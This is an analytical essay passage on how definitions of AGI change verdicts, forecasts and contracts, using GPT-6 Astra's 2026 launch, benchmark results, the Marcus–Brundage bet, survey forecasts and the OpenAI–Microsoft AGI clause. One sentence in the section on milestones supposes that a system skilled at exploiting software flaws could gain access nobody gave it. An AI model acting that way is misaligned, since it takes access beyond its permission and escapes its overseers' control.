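How general a group is depends heavily on how it assigns tasks. Suppose agent B has a partner that solves both tasks at level 3 and, at every other level, the one task that B fails. If a coordinator sends each task to an agent that can solve it, the pair solves all ten tasks and is perfectly general. If the coordinator chooses at random, the pair has a 50% chance at each task outside level 3, so its expected curve is the same as B's. The thousand narrow programs that could together pass Nilsson's employment test would also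 need a way to choose the right program for each job.

A better coordinator could therefore make a group general quite suddenly, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice straight away. They suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. Someone still has to decide which domains to include and how many are enough.

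The group may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work and hired human experts for narrow tasks. This definition is generous, because if the agents hire a surgeon to operate, the surgical skill is the surgeon's. A tester can still measure what such a group achieves, but should report which people took part and what they did.

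## How the definition changes verdicts, forecasts and contracts

A model can count as AGI under one definition and fall far short under another. This became a practical matter in September 2026, when two executives linked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the arrival of AGI. The choice of definition can also shift forecasts by decades, and for several years it affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### What Brockman and Huang said

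Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hedged. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him telling reporters at Astra's launch on 3 September that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. (The AGI Society cites this interview for his flatter remark that "we're there", but the published text does not contain it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) places a similar remark at the launch briefing.)

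The claim that an AGI era has begun is hard to refute. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that the smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of today's features. An AGI era could likewise begin with a model that is not an AGI. OpenAI's official launch posts left the term out and listed benchmark results instead. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

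Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" but did not define it. He had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, but there he was responding to a specific definition. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value forever.

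Fridman's test is very demanding in one way, but a successful company may need only some of the abilities that people have. There is no evidence that Astra passes it. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) that the idea stays hypothetical until an agent alone, or one person with a model, builds such a business.

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a financial interest makes a definition less fit to be a public standard, but doesn't make it false. Huang's September post is harder to assess than such a definition because he gave no standard.

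### Astra's high and low scores

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains dozens of results. Some of the best and worst come from the same field:

| Field | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | ExploitBench: 100% | ExploitGym: 42.4% |
| Academic questions | GPQA Diamond: 96.0% | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: 57.2% |
| Professional work | BrowseComp: 91.5% | AutomationBench: 41.4% |
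| Mathematics and biology | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% | GeneBench Pro: 37.1% |

Both security tests measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the first. OpenAI worried that models might have read about the older flaws in training, so it built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, but the drop is a good reason not to infer a general ability from one perfect score.

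Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is low, but it is more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also did better on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0%. If Astra's overall level makes it an AGI, then Fable 5.1 is one too, though neither Brockman nor Huang called it one.

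The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the journalist Emily Forlini compared saved copies of the launch page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup. Variation of that size hardly matters for the gap between 97.6% and 41.4%, but it does matter for close comparisons between rival models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so Astra's September scores don't describe the best systems of December.

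Results from other systems, such as the unreleased model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, don't count for Astra. The AGI Society's comparison lists evidence from earlier GPT models, rather than from Astra, for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain. Poor performance by other systems doesn't count against Astra either. Basil Halperin, an economist, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached the level of a well-educated adult, and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

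Astra does have mathematical results of its own. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI lowered it to 186.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to his bet with Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

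They expected four of the tasks to be within reach of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it

Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a layperson's specification. The last four are at the limit of what the best humans can do: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

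A system that does everything on the list short of that limit has completed only six tasks, so it must also complete at least two of the last four to pass. Hardly any human could do this, so the test sets a much higher standard than the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus. The consultancy Forrester similarly objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks belong to superintelligence.

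The terms are generous in other respects. They include no physical tasks, and developers may spend around $1 million on computing and ten person-weeks of work adapting a system to a task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide the outcome and may take months to do so.

*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. According to a summary in *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, his later reply to Huang credited Astra with one or two. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and its formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the proof translation task. But for proof translation, the judges would want to see 20 proofs out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

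### One model, many verdicts

Forrester says that AGI is here. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It also described four stages, the lowest being "competent" AGI. Forrester judges that Astra has reached this stage because it wrote its own code libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3 games and learned within a session. Publishing the criteria a year in advance was good practice. But the main definition requires autonomy across domains, while a competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, so Astra can reach the lowest stage without meeting the definition.

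The table applies the main definitions and tests to Astra as it was in September 2026.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of a language model (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Earlier and weaker models already qualified |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | ChatGPT was at this level in 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not tested | There is no agreed set of tasks or pass mark |
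| "Competent" stage (Forrester) | Met | Forrester's own judgement |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not tested | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across the economy |
| Profile of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested | The published profiles stop at GPT-5 |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Not tested | The evidence covers only puzzle games |
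| Every human cognitive ability (Hassabis) | Not tested | One missing ability would be enough to fail |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met | At most one or two so far, by Marcus's count |
| All ordinary jobs (Nilsson) | Not met | Many of the jobs are physical |
| A $1 billion company (Fridman) | Not tested | Nobody has reported an attempt |

Astra meets the undemanding definitions and fails the two most demanding ones. Nobody has tested it against most of the definitions in between. More evidence could therefore settle much of the dispute if the people involved first agreed on which test to run.

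A single failure also has different consequences under different definitions. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra fails Hassabis's definition. It could still be a Competent AGI, which must succeed at most tasks but not all, and outperform people at most paid work.

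*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a cognitive profile or on learning. Economic definitions were inconclusive because there was no evidence about whether the systems could replace workers. One author chose and scored all the definitions, so others need to repeat the exercise, but the verdicts on Astra are divided in much the same way.

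### The *Nature* essay

Seven months before Huang's post, four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), begins by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument and collects replies from philosophers.

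Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but hold that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans are generally intelligent and pocket calculators are not. People infer one another's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. They conclude that language models meet it because the models now do expert work in many fields, which is stronger evidence than people usually have about one another.

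Chen and colleagues spend much of the essay answering objections, and several of their answers amount to rejecting a rival definition. Language models need far more examples than children do, but they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet defines intelligence as the speed of learning. Chen and colleagues also say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent, but OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. So even if every factual claim in the essay is true, it can't establish that AGI exists as Chollet or OpenAI defines it.

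The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a large enough table of stored answers could carry on any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He adds that it is reasonable to treat good answers from humans and machines differently, because we have independent reasons to think that another person's mind works as ours does, and no such reasons for a computer.

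His second point is the stronger one. The table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues claim only that behaviour is evidence. Maudlin then cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. His argument also depends on which definition of intelligence he is using, since the table could be intelligent by Legg and Hutter's.

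In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. But this argument would apply to people too. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the workings of neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent.

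Daniel Story, another philosopher, finds it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias when critics require control of a body. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by excluding movement from "cognitive tasks", as many definitions of AGI do, but that would be a choice about what to count rather than a discovery about machines.

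*Turing cycles* (2026) points to another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A ten-year-old is generally intelligent but can't do most of the cognitive work that adults do, so evidence that a machine has general intelligence of some kind isn't yet evidence that it matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, similarly accuses the essay of redefining what AGI has historically meant. Researchers have used the term in several ways from the start, so his charge would be more persuasive if he named the definition that the essay abandons.

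### Why two survey questions gave dates 69 years apart

Forecasts of AGI depend on the definition even when people agree about how fast machines are improving. Suppose a forecaster thinks that machines can do 40% of tasks today and will master another 2% of all tasks each year. They would then do half of all tasks in five years, 90% in 25 years and all of them in 30. The forecaster could give any of these as the date of AGI, depending on what share of tasks the definition requires.

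AI Impacts, a research group, found a much stranger effect in a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It randomly assigned each researcher to estimate either when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, or when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

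AI Impacts also asked the question in two ways. Some people gave a year for each of three given probabilities, while others gave a probability for each of three given dates. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later forecasts. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so its headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

For tasks, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports, that year was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For occupations it was 2116.

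The order makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier, not 69 years later. Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups held such different views to begin with.

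The most plausible explanation is that people think of different things when they answer the questions. "Every task" may suggest puzzles and chores like those on which AI has been improving, while an occupation suggests a surgeon or a salesperson, with colleagues, customers and responsibility for mistakes. The people asked about occupations also first had to consider several particular jobs and name one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably made them think harder about obstacles. Some may also have considered adoption, despite the instructions.

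Neither date is a forecast of AGI as OpenAI defines it, because both questions use "every" where the charter uses "most". They also include physical work. A researcher who answered 2047 could agree with Huang that AGI has arrived, if Huang meant something like the breadth of a language model. The gap between the two dates is far larger than most changes from one survey to the next. The much-discussed 13-year shift in the date for tasks, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, is less than a fifth of the difference that the wording made.

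### Questions with exact criteria

Forecasting sites try to avoid this by listing criteria that a judge can check. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. On related questions, forecasters put the chance that an AI would reliably answer questions about a novel at 99%, and that one would translate arbitrary proofs at 90%, both before 2030. These forecasts are compatible, because people can expect AI to do most of the bet's tasks eventually and still doubt that it will do eight of them by the end of 2027.

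The site also has two questions about AGI itself, a weaker and a stronger one. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a wide range of exam subjects, with at least 75% in each |
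| Reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot body |

The largest difference is that the stronger question requires a system to assemble the model car. A system without a body can't do this, however intelligent it is, but it can meet every condition of the weaker question. Much of the gap between forecasts for the two questions therefore reflects expectations about robots. The stronger question also leaves out the Atari game, so it is not more demanding in every respect.

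Exact criteria can also produce odd results. The weaker question requires the system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, to make sure it hasn't memorised the answers. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, so it could fail this condition even if it can prove new theorems. None of the eight conditions involves holding a job, so a forecast for either question is a poor guide to when machines will do most paid work, although people often quote these forecasts as dates for AGI.

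Halperin prefers a measure that needs no definition of AGI. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of around 10% a year would therefore push real rates close to 10%. They are far below that, and Astra's release barely moved them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases.

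In a survey Halperin helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. This is evidence against an imminent economic transformation, or at least a widespread belief in one. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because a machine could match people at every cognitive task while regulation, costs or caution kept its economic effect small for years.

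### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" in the charter's definition gave the board a lot of discretion. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would cut off Microsoft's access to the most valuable systems, while Microsoft would gain from a late declaration or none.

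In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements might generate $100 billion and so count as AGI under this test. A machine that could do everything people do might fail it if competitors had similar machines and drove prices down to cost. The test also concerned what systems were *capable* of earning, so the companies could still have disagreed about profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

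In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would also have fewer consequences than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

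The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but the public announcement gave no criteria for the experts to apply. If they had met to consider Astra, they would first have had to choose among definitions that lead to opposite verdicts, and their choice would have determined when the payments stopped.

The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026 and removed AGI from it. According to *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever technology OpenAI develops. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era in September therefore did not change what either company owed the other.

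## Whether the term should be kept

OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract in April 2026, and some critics want researchers and governments to drop the term too. They call it vague, contested or empty, and these objections are easy to confuse. A vague word, such as "bald", has unclear borders. People disagree about a contested word, such as "democracy", because they value different things. An empty word refers to nothing real, like "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. A sharper definition would fix vagueness, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement over values or give an empty word something real to refer to.

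### Vagueness

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. From far away the destination is clear, but on arrival people disagree about whether they are there yet. The policy researcher Helen Toner similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026). Twenty years ago, when AI systems filtered spam or recognised zip codes, the term was clear enough as a name for something far more capable. The best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

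The comparison illustrates how a word can be useful without a sharp border. A driver leaving New York can set off for the Bay Area without deciding whether Santa Cruz belongs to it. Likewise, researchers in 2006 could tell that a chess program wasn't an AGI without deciding whether an AGI must be able to make coffee.

But the comparison assumes that the disputed places are close together. Toner explains that this once seemed likely for AGI, because if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are jagged, it may meet one definition many years before another. Toner imagines three people discussing "AGI". One means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain,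 consciousness included. They are more like travellers who agree to drive west when one is going to Denver and another to San Francisco than like drivers arguing about Santa Cruz.

Being able to recognize AGI from a distance also doesn't help anyone whose obligations begin when it is reached. If the passengers have promised to pay the driver on entering the Bay Area, they need to know where it starts. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology similarly depended on where AGI begins.

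Some of the vagueness is in the word "can". In a LessWrong discussion of Toner's essay, also titled *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a commenter asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. The answer could also be the Stone Age, if all people lacked was the right surroundings, or never, if one person has to do it alone in a room with a notepad. The same three answers are possible for a model that succeeds only with a good harness or a team of other models, and a more precise list of tasks would not show which is right.

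### Contestedness

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described words whose proper use involves endless disputes about their proper use. He imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height or spin. Each team's supporters have good reasons for calling it the champion, and no general rule can decide between them. Gallie thought "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work in much the same way.

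His first five conditions for such a concept fit AGI well. The word must credit someone with an achievement, and even people who fear AGI would regard building it as one. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give movement no weight, while a rival scheme gives sensing and movement half the weight. What counts as the achievement must be able to change with circumstances, as it did when physical tasks dropped out of common definitions. Finally, each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions, so an argument about whether a machine is AGI may partly be about which abilities are worth building.

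Gallie realised that these conditions do not separate a contested concept from a confused one. The supporters might wrongly believe that all the teams are playing the same game, when one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He therefore added that all sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and that it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to develop what the example achieved. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers the shared example the key to the whole theory.

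It is unclear whether AGI has the kind of shared original example that Gallie requires. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that humans are general, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention them. The Dartmouth proposal may be a better candidate, because Gallie allows the example to be a loose tradition, such as the one many democrats trace to the French Revolution. AGI also arguably meets Gallie's last condition, that disputes help develop the concept. Chollet designed his puzzles because he disagreed with people who equated intelligence with skill, and they gave the field a new kind of test.

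*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, June 2026) relies on this partial fit to predict that evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper also describes the definitions from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet as measuring three different quantities. If that is right, much of the dispute is confusion of the sort Gallie worried about, and three separate names would clear it up. People would still argue over which quantity deserves the name "AGI", because the name attracts money and attention.

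Contestedness is a weak reason to abandon a word. Gallie used his last two conditions to defend the continued use of contested words, and "democracy" remains in use although its meaning is disputed. His theory is also open to doubt. *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen's (2021) study of it, concludes that attempts to prove that such concepts exist have arguably failed.

### An audit of definitions

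Aguilera Briones proposes examining both the definitions and the people who control them. The first part grades a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, without adding up the grades. The criteria are whether the definition provides a test that a system could fail, requires breadth, is explicit about its position on autonomy, has a precise standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time.

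| Definition | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Precise standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Profile of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
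| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

The first row is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common formulations. OpenAI's charter gets only a partial grade for autonomy because it requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no way to check for them.

In the second part, which is ungraded, the auditor records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system has met it, who gains from a verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision. OpenAI wrote its charter and can revise it alone. It stands to gain either way, because declaring AGI helps it raise money and waiting may postpone regulation. The charter names nobody to certify the result. ARC Prize publishes its benchmark in numbered versions and discloses its prizes, but its designers still control the tasks. Aguilera Briones argues that countries that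 import such definitions need enough expertise to dispute them and refuse revisions.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether independent scorers would agree. Some grades are debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues get a high grade for testability, but the lack of a fixed set of questions could justify a partial one under the audit's rules. Chollet's high grade fits the ARC-AGI puzzles better than his definition, since nobody can compute his formula. The second part is more reliable because anyone can check most of its answers against public documents, and it would be useful even to people who reject the five criteria.

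### Emptiness

The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston and says that it "does not refer to anything real", in a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). In her view, better concepts can explain everything it was once used to explain.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a single inner quantity makes people or machines succeed at everything. If Gopnik is right that different problems need different and sometimes conflicting abilities, there may be no such quantity. But most definitions of AGI don't try to explain anything. Phlogiston had to exist for the theory of burning to be true, whereas a machine could outperform people at most paid work whatever the reason for its success. 4gravitons replies to Vallor by treating AGI as an economic term, and the comparison with phlogiston fails on that reading.

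A lack of agreement doesn't make the term empty either. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) separates two problems with the phrase "artificial intelligence". The phrase doesn't refer to a well-defined class of objects, and nobody agrees on the conditions for belonging to the class. AGI certainly has the second problem. But once someone adopts a set of conditions, such as the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, whether any machine meets them is largely a factual question.

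### Harm

Even if the term "AGI" is meaningful, using it can do harm. Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that governments and the largest technology companies were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would bring.

Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI lets executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money, and gives politicians an excuse to neglect present problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that AGI will solve climate change, so people need not worry about the emissions from AI. Hanna and Bender also say such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who warn of an AI catastrophe help sustain the same picture of supremely capable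 machines.

Schmidt's argument is bad, since a promised solution doesn't reduce emissions today. But banning the word probably wouldn't help much. Several of Hanna and Bender's other examples, including the California governor's suggestion that technology could solve homelessness, were about "AI" rather than "AGI". Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which badly understates the abilities of models that do research mathematics and operate computers.

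*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, mainly argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The shared term hides disagreement, and a vague goal lets researchers decide after an experiment what it showed. Definitions that look purely technical conceal choices about what is valuable. The paper also describes a "generality debt", which developers run up when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a system for a specific use, such as translation in a hospital, but not for every possible use. The paper recommends replacing the single goal with many specific ones and involving more communities and academic disciplines in choosing them.

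The point about generality debt is the most convincing. Other problems on the list, such as chasing benchmark scores and unequal access to computing power, would exist without AGI as a goal. The paper claims that pursuing AGI makes them worse, but it has no comparison to show by how much. It also concedes that better definitions might reduce the damage. For anyone who still wants a single goal, it proposes supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague and contested as AGI.

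### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a company's declaration of AGI should not change anyone's plans. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone because its explosion was undeniable and changed the world at once. AGI has no such visible threshold. Its economic effects depend on new products, trained workers and changes in the law, and these took decades for electricity and computers.

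They also distinguish a system's *capability*, which is what it can do, from its *power*, which is what people let it do. This distinction creates a dilemma for definitions of AGI. A definition based on effects, such as OpenAI's, depends on a system's power as much as its capability. A system can't outperform medical researchers, for instance, if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients. A definition based on test scores avoids this problem, but developers can train for the tests without making anything useful.

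The argument is strong against treating a single threshold as the moment when everything changes, but weaker as a claim that no threshold matters. A system that can turn software flaws into working attacks might gain access that nobody gave it, so people do not fully control how much power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that improves itself without limit, because its effects could be sudden. They point out that such a system need not be AGI, and that an AGI need not be able to improve itself, which is a reason to watch for particular abilities.

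### What a vague term can still do

Researchers can organise their work around a vague term. Those at Goertzel's 2006 workshop didn't need to agree on a definition before they met. Planners can use a vague term too. A government that expects machines to do most office work can begin to reform unemployment insurance before anyone decides whether "most" means 60% or 90%.

Aguilera Briones accepts that the right amount of precision depends on the purpose. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, and those who want an early warning can tolerate false alarms, but contracts and laws need a definite answer. Todd similarly judges definitions by whether they help identify important concepts.

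When precision matters, several separate measures can replace the single threshold. A regulator could require stronger security once a model passes a test of hacking skill, and human oversight once it can work alone for a week. A labour ministry could track the share of jobs that machines do as cheaply as people. Neither would first have to decide whether a system is AGI, and forecasts of these measures are easier to prove wrong than forecasts of AGI.

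### The substitutes

Other writers have proposed new terms, which measure quite different things.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Skill, access to computers, autonomy, speed and number of copies |
| Transformative AI | The size of the change in society |
| Superintelligence | How far a system exceeds the best humans |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | How fast a system learns important tasks, and how many it can learn |
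| Fully automated AI research | Whether AI can develop better AI without people |
| Self-sufficient AI | Whether AI could keep itself running without people |

According to Business Insider, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" because "AGI" reminds people of science fiction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. The system he describes runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the hardware that trained it can run millions of copies.

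This is more informative than most definitions of AGI, but it combines properties that can occur separately. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it mixes capability with power, since people decide whether a system may order materials or direct experiments. The condition about copies also has an odd effect, since it can exclude a model because it was trained efficiently. If one company's training hardware can run five million copies of a model, and a rival trains an identical model on a tenth of that hardware, the rival can run only 500,000 copies and its model fails the definition.

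The term "transformative AI" leaves out the comparison with human minds. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do this by greatly speeding up one important area of science, even if it were useless at everything else, but an AGI might not be transformative if it cost too much to run.

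The drawback is that nobody can confirm a revolution until it is under way. Karnofsky therefore adds a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. One is being able to perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and for roughly what human workers would cost. The other two, one through scientific research and the other through technologies such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, still depend on a historic transformation.

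"Transformative AI" is also a vague term. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), reports that most people who read the short definition imagined a much smaller change than he and his colleagues meant, which was one bigger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides transformative AI into levels in response to this uncertainty, much as Morris and colleagues do with AGI.

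Toner suggests the term "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, because superintelligence is distant enough to serve as a direction, as AGI once was. A LessWrong post discussing her essay replies that AI may soon be superintelligent in fields where a computer can check the answers. If so, superintelligence will also stop being distant enough for this use. For predictions of a sudden change, Toner recommends naming the ability that would cause it. Fully automated AI research might set off very rapid progress, AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent job losses, and self-sufficient AI could do without humans.

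These narrower terms are better than "AGI" for laws, contracts and forecasts, provided someone also specifies a test. "AGI" can still name a research field or a distant aim.

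## What quantum computers could add to reasoning

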